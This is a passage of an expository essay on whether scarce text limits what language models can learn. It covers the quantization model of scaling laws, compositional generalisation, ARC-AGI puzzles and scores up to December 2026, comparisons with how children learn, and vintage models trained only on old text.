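In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked over 8,900 answers, scoring accuracy from 0 to 1. Among 16 of the models, parameter count and the number of published works on a topic explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families, while a tenfold larger literature raised it by about 0.08. The 0.08 figure may understate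 the value of repetition, because a topic with more papers also contains more for a model to memorize. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicts recall in many languages and that the effect appears early in training.

### The skills model

Recognising a wormsnake or naming Dante's birthplace requires little abstraction. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that covers general procedures as well as facts. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta, such as knowing a fact, adding two numbers or continuing a numbered list. In their theory, a network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns skills in order of how often they are useful.

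They also assume that frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most useful skill helps with a share of examples equal to

$$p_k = c\,k^{-(1+a)}$$

where c makes the shares add up to 1. With a = 0.34, the tenth skill comes up about 22 times less often than the first, and the hundredth 22 times less often than the tenth.

Suppose a network needs τ examples to learn any skill. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill the network can learn, number n, is the one with exactly τ:

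$$D\,c\,n^{-(1+a)} = \tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{cD}{\tau}\right)^{1/(1+a)}$$

The number of skills therefore grows as D^(1/(1+a)).

Each missing skill adds to the loss. If a missing skill costs the same amount, Δ, every time it would have helped, the reducible loss is the sum over all the skills after n:

$$L - L_{\min} = \Delta \sum_{k>n} c\,k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{\Delta c}{a}\,n^{-a} \propto D^{-a/(1+a)}$$

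The approximation replaces the sum with an integral, and the last step substitutes the expression for n.

The same theory gives an estimate of a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−a). The exponent for parameters in the Chinchilla formula is 0.34, which gives a = 0.34. With that value, ten times the data multiplies the number of skills learned by 10^0.746, or about 5.6, and reduces the reducible loss to 10^(−0.254), or about 56%, of its previous value.

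Other measurements give lower values of *a*. Smith and colleagues measured the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts and found a power law with *a* ≈ 0.24. Michaud and colleagues got *a* = 0.083 from the losses of the Pythia models, a family of open language models.

| Source of a | a | Skills from ten times the data | Reducible loss left | Data needed to halve that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
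| Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 5.6 times as many | 56% | 15 times as much |
| Scholarly concepts | 0.24 | 6.4 times as many | 64% | 36 times as much |
| Pythia models | 0.083 | 8.4 times as many | 84% | 8,500 times as much |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the exponent describes how the total loss falls, including the part that no model can remove. But in every row, more data adds skills much faster than it reduces the loss, since each new skill is useful less often than the ones before it.

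### What a fixed stock of text leaves out

If the amount of text is fixed, the theory limits n no matter how much compute is added. Xu and colleagues apply the same limit to models trained repeatedly on the same text. With a = 0.34, going from DeepSeek V4's 33 trillion tokens to the roughly 110 trillion of usable text on the indexed web would let a model learn about 2.5 times as many skills but none rarer than those, and 74% of the reducible loss would remain.

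In this theory, a concept is rare if it seldom helps predict text, so its rarity is a poor measure of its importance. A surgical technique described by three specialists could matter more than thousands of skills that help a model complete product reviews.

The formula depends on D divided by τ, so halving the number of examples needed per skill has the same effect as doubling the amount of text. Nobody has tested whether the roughly fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues predicted for ensembles applies equally to rare skills, but if it did, ensembles would learn 3.4 times as many of them.

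The theory covers only skills that help to predict existing text. A concept that would help with none of it has a frequency of zero, so a larger D adds no examples from which a model could learn it. The theory does not address whether a model could form such a concept in some other way. It can still cover a concept nobody has written down if the concept helps with prediction, as rotation did in modular addition.

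### Do networks learn skills one at a time?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset built to fit its assumptions, with 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency and mostly learned each one suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The number of tasks learned grew with the amount of data about as predicted.

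The results for language were less clear, since on most tokens the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of making one sudden jump. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters training would adjust to predict them better, assuming that each group reflects one skill. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the 1.08 they expected, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Smith and colleagues found almost the same exponent for scholarly concepts, but the uncertainty is so large that the agreement could be luck.

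The assumption that learning is sudden may not matter much. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that the shape of the overall loss curve depends mainly on when a model learns each item, and much less on how the loss on that item falls. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

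The idea of a minimum number of examples has better support, at least for facts. In experiments with invented biographies, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that a model may not learn a fact if the fact is too rare or the model too small. The threshold probably differs between kinds of knowledge, which could explain how sudden learning of single items produces the steady rise that Udandarao's and Kandpal's teams saw. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in examples takes the same share of concepts past their thresholds.

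But the threshold is not strict. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what models learned and forgot over intervals of 20,000 updates. The models learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times in an interval, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

Even a perfect fit to the loss curve wouldn't prove that models learn general skills. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) had already derived the same exponent for data, a/(1 + a), by assuming that a learner needs to see each item only once. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) treats both theories as accounts of memorisation.

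### Skills that build on one another

The theory treats skills as independent, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Someone who can't add will not learn long multiplication, however many examples they see. But a learner who already knows the parts of a skill may need only a few examples of the whole, which matters for rare concepts.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, examined copies of models saved during the first trillion tokens of training. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in three before both. The order in which models learned the tasks was similar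 across models, with an average correlation of 0.81.

These results fit the idea that complex skills depend on simpler ones, but how often each skill appears in the training data could also explain much of the agreement between models. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tend to be common or rare in every text dataset they examined, so models trained on different datasets see similar numbers of examples of each skill. The exceptions show that a model can sometimes do a combined task before it passes a separate test of the parts.

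The exponents in scaling laws also test the theory. It predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, since a/(1 + a) is always less than a. The original Chinchilla exponents were close to this prediction, but the corrected fit of 2024, with about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, contradicts it. If 0.37 is right, ten times the data would leave 43% of the reducible loss instead of 56%. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino" model, in which a network starts on one skill as it finishes another. This model predicts equal exponents, which seems to fit published results better. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents across many earlier studies and found them too messy to settle the question.

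If skills depend on one another, a network would need fewer examples of a skill after learning related ones, so τ would not be a constant. The network could then learn more of the rare skills from a fixed amount of text than the formula predicts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training gave a network the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

### New combinations of known concepts

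A model that can combine concepts doesn't need examples of each combination. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using photographs of objects that, as far as they could determine, never appeared together in CLIP's training data. Given a caption, CLIP found the right photograph about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. It was slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph.

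Performance depended on how common each object was separately. The researchers predicted it from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies (for two objects, the square root of their product). If one object appears in a million training examples and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. A rare object therefore limits performance even on combinations the model has never seen.

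The test was fairly easy because CLIP could find a picture of a dog and a piano by matching each object separately, without representing how they relate. Some combinations may also have been less new than they seemed, because the researchers counted an object only if the caption mentioned it, and captions often leave out background objects.

In a stricter experiment, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*) trained image-recognition networks to identify two properties, such as shape and colour, with most of the combinations left out of the training data. A wider variety of properties and combinations in training helped the networks with unseen combinations, much as a wider variety of tasks helped the small regression models. Adding more images of the combinations already in the training data didn't help.

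With enough variety, the networks began to represent each combination as a sum of its parts. A network that does this can work out a combination it has never seen:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Uselis and colleagues proved that with a perfect structure of this kind, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to recognise all the others. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that means 200 of the 10,000 combinations. CLIP and DINO, another widely used family of image models, did better than chance on similar tests but were far from perfect. Part of the reason may be that most adjective-noun combinations, such as "melted apple", are missing or very rare even among 400 million captioned web images.

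*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) studies the related problem of when a simplified network that has learned that a > b and b > c can infer that a > c. It gives a criterion for when the observed facts allow only one rule for combining them, so in principle a few well-chosen examples can be enough to determine the rule.

Being able to combine concepts makes each one more useful to a model, so each missing concept is a larger loss. A model that lacks 10% of the basic concepts in a field cannot form 19% of the possible pairs or 27% of the triples. Collecting more examples of the rarest concepts would therefore help with many combinations at once, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend a more even balance of objects in training data.

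Balancing how often concepts appear in training data may also make models less likely to rely on shortcuts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that language models learning to compare countries or people at first relied on how often the names appeared in the training text. This reliance was much weaker when the researchers evened out the frequencies.

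Most of this research concerns objects, colours and shapes. Combining abstract ideas is harder to test, partly because it is harder to tell whether a combination is new. (Reinforcement learning can also teach models to combine skills, by a different route.)

### Looking things up

A model can use facts it didn't learn in training if they are supplied with the question. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer to each question, the models no longer had trouble with rare facts. In a more realistic test, a search program chose three paragraphs for each question. This raised accuracy for facts of every frequency, especially rare ones, although the search worked slightly less well for those.

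A model may need hundreds of documents to learn something in training, but only one good document to look it up. Lookup therefore largely solves the problem of rarity for facts that someone has written down and the model can find. Concepts are more difficult than the facts in these tests, where the paragraphs contained the answers and the models only had to read them. To use an unfamiliar mathematical method from a single paper, a model also has to understand the ideas it builds on, some of which may also have been too rare to learn.

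## ARC-AGI puzzles and the comparison with human learners

A shortage of text about a concept would matter little to a model that could learn the concept from two or three examples. People often learn this fast, and the ARC-AGI puzzles test whether AI systems can too. Between 2019 and December 2026, the best systems went from failing most of these puzzles to solving nearly all of them, though many of these systems had probably been trained on similar puzzles. But children learn language from far fewer words than leading models are trained on.

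### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the puzzles to fit a definition of intelligence that he proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone was a poor measure, he argued, because a developer can get a high score on almost any single task by supplying enough practice or building in enough knowledge. In simplified form, his formula is

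$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left(\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right)$$

Priors are what the system knew about a task at the start, and experience is the information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the test cases differ more from the practice cases. Under this definition, intelligence depends partly on how much data a learner needs. If two systems start with almost no priors and reach the same skill, but the second needs ten times as much experience, the second is a tenth as intelligent at that task, other things being equal.

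*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficiency at learning new skills is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle contains at least two pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets a new grid and has two attempts to draw the one that the rule would produce. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. In this smaller, made-up example, numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

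$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&0&0\\3&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\3&2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}4&0&4\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\4&1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

In both pairs, every coloured cell ends up in the bottom row. The new grid is harder:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0&0\\0&0&6\\7&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\;?$$

The 5 and the 7 are in the same column, so they can't both move to the bottom row. Someone who sees the cells as solid objects falling will leave the 7 where it is and put the 5 on top of it, in the middle row. Neither example shows one cell landing on another, so the solver has to supply the idea of solid objects.

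Chollet limited the puzzles to "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually have by age four, because he wanted people and machines to start with similar priors. The puzzles need no language or facts, and each has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by memorising earlier answers.

### Scores from 2019 to December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet runs with Mike Knoop and others, has released two harder versions. It announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026.

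| Version | Human result | Early AI result | Recent AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two testers solved each puzzle | 24% (November 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | People solved every game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81.2%, or 100% with reasoning kept between moves (December 2026) |

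Between 2 and 10 people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*. A puzzle could therefore pass the human-solvability check even if most of the people who tried it failed, and a typical person would not score 100%.

For years, larger training datasets did little to raise scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best 2024 entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the example pairs of each puzzle. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did better still, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that base models without this reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March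 2026, despite years of growth in training text. The improvement therefore came much more from letting models work on each puzzle than from adding training text.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81. When the company Poetiq made the same model repeatedly check and revise its answers, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle, 38 times the cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

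The latest competition results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a limit of $50 in computing for 120 competition puzzles, or 42 cents each. The winner scored far higher than Gemini and Poetiq had a year earlier and, if that limit still applied in 2026, did so at about a seventieth of the cost.

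### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can take a few actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided copying existing games. They also considered two of their own games too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

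The score compares the number of actions that a model and a person need on their first encounter with a game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at launch for each completed level:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2$$

The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scored 1%. A model that finished every level using 25% more actions than the person would score 64%. A low score can therefore reflect slow learning as well as failure to finish levels.

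Scores rose very quickly. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extended the trend and expected models to solve the test by the end of the year. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9%, for about $19,000 in total, with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard setup and 100% when it could keep its reasoning.

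OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history let GPT-5.6 Sol solve all six levels of a game. No model on the official ranking had got past the first. The higher scores seem fairer for a comparison with people, since a human player doesn't forget after every move how they worked out the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the test.

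Some of the best systems play by writing down a theory of the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software that makes a model decide which objects and properties to track, then write the game's rules as a program. The software checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened in the game so far. The model uses the program to plan its moves and revises it when a prediction fails. With Claude models, this approach scored about 99% on the public games, although the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by running it inside a general agent system.

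GPT-6 Astra did something similar without special software. It expressed the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that, after a few minutes of play, a model can form a rule that nobody has written down. But the designers built the games from familiar ideas such as collisions and symmetry, so the rules are new combinations of known concepts. Faisal reports that the foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

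### Practice on similar puzzles

How efficiently these models learn depends on how much they trained on similar puzzles beforehand. The foundation keeps its official test puzzles private, but a developer can train a model on many puzzles of the same type. The model can generate the puzzles itself, try to solve them, and keep the reasoning that led to correct answers. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this could scale to millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that leading models received such training for the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it.

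The testers gave Gemini 3 grids of bare numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, which suggests that it had seen ARC data in training.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Guanghan Ning checked Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 using Witness, Ning's private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. The check covered one small set of games and one model, and nobody has published a similar check for later models.

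In Chollet's formula, all of this practice counts as experience, so a high score after a million practice puzzles indicates less intelligence than the same score after none. Chollet and colleagues also argue that models reason well only in fields that their training data covers and where a program can check answers. If they are right, missing data would limit reasoning as well as knowledge. But the practice puzzles don't have to come from people. If this practice explains the high scores, models got better at forming rules by using data they had made themselves, and a shortage of human text would not have prevented that improvement.

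### Very small systems

A few systems solve ARC puzzles without training on any text. CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu released in 2025, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts with random parameters for every puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, which means minimising

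$$\text{length of the rule} + \text{length of the corrections}$$

Listing a grid of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours takes about 332 bits, and listing three takes about 1,000. A short rule that generates all three needs far fewer, and an almost correct rule needs extra bits to fix its mistakes. The same short description then fills in the missing grid. This resembles the way weight decay favours a general rule over memorised sums, but here a single puzzle is enough. The designers built in symmetry, so the network doesn't have to learn separately that a rule works the same way in a rotated grid.

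The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has 7 million parameters and improves its answer in up to 16 rounds. It learned from about a thousand puzzles and many altered copies with rotated grids and swapped colours. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger network that also learned only from ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one chip. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules using hand-written tools for recognising patterns, and costs $0.000035 per puzzle.

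| System | Parameters | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC-type puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | ARC puzzles | 76% | 17% |
| AlexNot | None | Hand-written tools | Not reported | 13% |

So a system can find many abstract rules without trillions of tokens, if its design suits the problem. The designers' knowledge of grids replaced a large amount of data, much as the right coordinates helped the orbit model. But the scores fall steeply on the harder puzzles, and none of these systems could learn chemistry or write a sentence. An ARC puzzle contains nearly everything needed to solve it, whereas with most scientific concepts, a learner has to know a good deal before a few examples are enough.

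### Children and language models

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so by the age of 13 most have heard fewer than 100 million. DeepSeek V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is at least 260,000 times as many. Even Chinchilla was trained on about 11,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

Part of this gap exists because large models and children learn different things. A large model can answer questions about law and medicine in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. The BabyLM challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, allows a closer comparison by limiting training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Much of the text is the kind of language children encounter, such as transcribed speech and children's books.

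Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text and gradually making it harder, but this mostly didn't help. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined next-word prediction with filling in hidden words. It chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, close to the 89% for individual people. It scored below 60% on questions about everyday knowledge, where guessing would give 50%.

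A program can therefore learn most English grammar from a hundred million words, but with current methods it gains much less understanding of the world from them than a child has. The organisers also found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher, so some of the data efficiency came from going over the same words many times. For the 2025 challenge, they limited training to ten passes over the data.

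### Sutskever's claim and the replies

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this their most fundamental problem. He said a teenager can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. He also thought people learn more robustly, without needing a carefully designed reward for every skill.

One reply is that evolution shaped the teenager's brain, and that this should count as training. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thought it explained much less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concluded that people may have a better learning method.

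The size of the genome supports him. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, while 33 trillion tokens contain about 86 trillion bits by the earlier estimate. The genome is too small to hold a substitute for all that text, but it can hold a way of learning and some useful biases, which would be priors in Chollet's formula. Counting evolution therefore makes people look less efficient by Chollet's measure, but evolution mostly gave them a better algorithm.

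Another reply is that children take in far more than words. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large model. But the byte count is a poor measure, because most of what the eyes take in repeats from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason without any of this visual input. The psychologist Michael Frank, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), adds that children learn by interacting with other people, who respond to what they say.

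The third reply compares different stages of learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called pretraining "crappy evolution", since it gives a model its general abilities before it attempts any particular task. On that view, one should compare a person learning a new skill with a model learning from examples in its prompt. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this comparison, and GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on most levels without any change to its parameters. This is the best answer to Sutskever so far, though the games last minutes and the model may have been trained on similar ones. People also keep what they learn for years and build on it, while a model loses what it learns in one game unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

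A gap in data efficiency between people and models is more a reason to expect better algorithms than a sign of a cap. Scarce text would cap abstraction in general only if every possible learning method needed as much text as today's methods do, and people learn from far less. Sutskever also concluded that human learning proves greater efficiency is possible, but he noted that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case matching people could take much more compute. Developers also can't tell from the example of the brain how to build such a method or how long it will take. In the experiments on repeated text, the best ensembles needed about a fifth as much text as standard training. That saving is small beside a gap of at least ten thousandfold, even if much of that gap reflects the models' broader knowledge.

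## Language models trained only on old text

It is hard to know which concepts a modern training dataset lacks, so some researchers train models, called vintage models, only on text from before a chosen date. They can then use any later discovery to test whether a model can form a concept missing from its data. Vintage models have shown little inventiveness so far, but they are tiny by current standards, partly because usable old text is scarce.

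### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of the test at an AI conference in New Delhi in early 2026. A developer would train a system on everything people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), Hassabis expects a system to pass within a decade.

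Other versions of this test don't require training a new model. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a current model on a discovery too recent for it to know and checking whether it asks the right questions. This test needs a more recent discovery whenever developers train a model on newer text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. The puzzles make recall harder, but a model that has read many explanations of a discovery may still recognise it.

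Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1911 doesn't work either. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge linked only causally to the question. For example, a model planning a tour of Europe for the summer of 1914 might avoid Belgium without mentioning a war.

Testers can give away the answer even to a model trained only on old text, because whoever writes the prompt knows which facts turned out to matter. If the prompt lists the constant speed of light next to the principle that motion is relative, the tester has already done part of Einstein's work, which was to pick out those two ideas when physics had many other open problems in 1905. A strict test would give the system a whole archive, let it request any experiment that was feasible at the time, and supply the results.

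### Talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. This is 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. All of the text was published before 1931, because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

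To separate the effect of old text from that of size, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web pages, with the same design and compute. Talkie came close to its twin in language understanding and numeracy but did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that the rest comes from bad scans and the different mix of subjects in old publications.

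Language models learn much less efficiently from old text when it is badly transcribed. All of the text had to be converted from paper, and the software introduced errors such as "Emerald Cit4" in a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. For the same compute, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription system.

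They also tested whether vintage models could learn to program, although the training text didn't mention digital computers. They showed pairs of vintage and modern models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Each model had 100 tries at a problem and needed only one correct answer. Under this generous rule, a model with a 1% chance of success on each try would solve the problem 63% of the time. The vintage models still did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example.

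The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet. If the letters have numbers from 0 to 25, the program in the prompt calculated

$$\text{coded letter} = (\text{letter} + 5) \bmod 26$$

Talkie had to write the program that decodes the message, and did so by changing the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model with 100 tries may also find the right one-character change by luck. In any case, people were writing about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931. Only the notation was new to the model, so its solution was at most a new combination of old concepts.

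### Later knowledge in old text

A vintage model is useful for this kind of test only if its training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. Library records can give the wrong date, and a reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that contained anachronistic phrases, but missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed laws from the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

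A very small leak could spoil the test. If one token in 100,000 came from later documents, talkie's training data would contain 2.6 million such tokens. That is about as much text as 26 books, and it could include a physics textbook.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks in a vintage model called TypewriterLM, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but correct answers about earlier events don't prove that the data are clean, because the model could have learned about those events from a modern history book. The researchers also used a modern model to select the events and score the answers, which biased the test towards events that the modern model had learned about. The test could easily miss a small leak, such as a footnote about photons.

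Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a base model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used one modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after this training. A judge trained on text about relativity could influence answers about physics in the same way. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

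If later text leaks into a vintage model's training data, the model can look more inventive than it is, but not less. Leaks are therefore more of a reason to doubt its successes than its failures.

### Machina Mirabilis and other small models

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is an early attempt at the test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The cutoff makes the task harder than Hassabis's version because the model would have to discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, before extending it to gravity.

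*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), by Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, describes an experiment of this kind, in which the tester gives a model only pre-relativity observations and consistency requirements, then judges whether the model's principles resemble Einstein's. The paper cites Machina Mirabilis as an attempt but maintains that no AI system has successfully introduced a new physical principle.

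A statement that resembles a modern concept is weak evidence that a model has formed that concept. A model trained on text from before 1900 could write that light comes in separate portions just by repeating Newton's idea that light consists of particles, which appears in many old books. A modern reader would think of quantum theory, but that theory also says that the energy of each portion depends on the light's frequency, and physicists can calculate measurable results from this. A judge should credit the model with the concept only if it can calculate such results too.

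GPT-1900 had fewer than 7 training tokens per parameter, a third of the Chinchilla ratio. If training made one pass over the text, it used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of talkie's compute. A model this small would probably struggle to follow a long argument in physics, let alone produce a new one.

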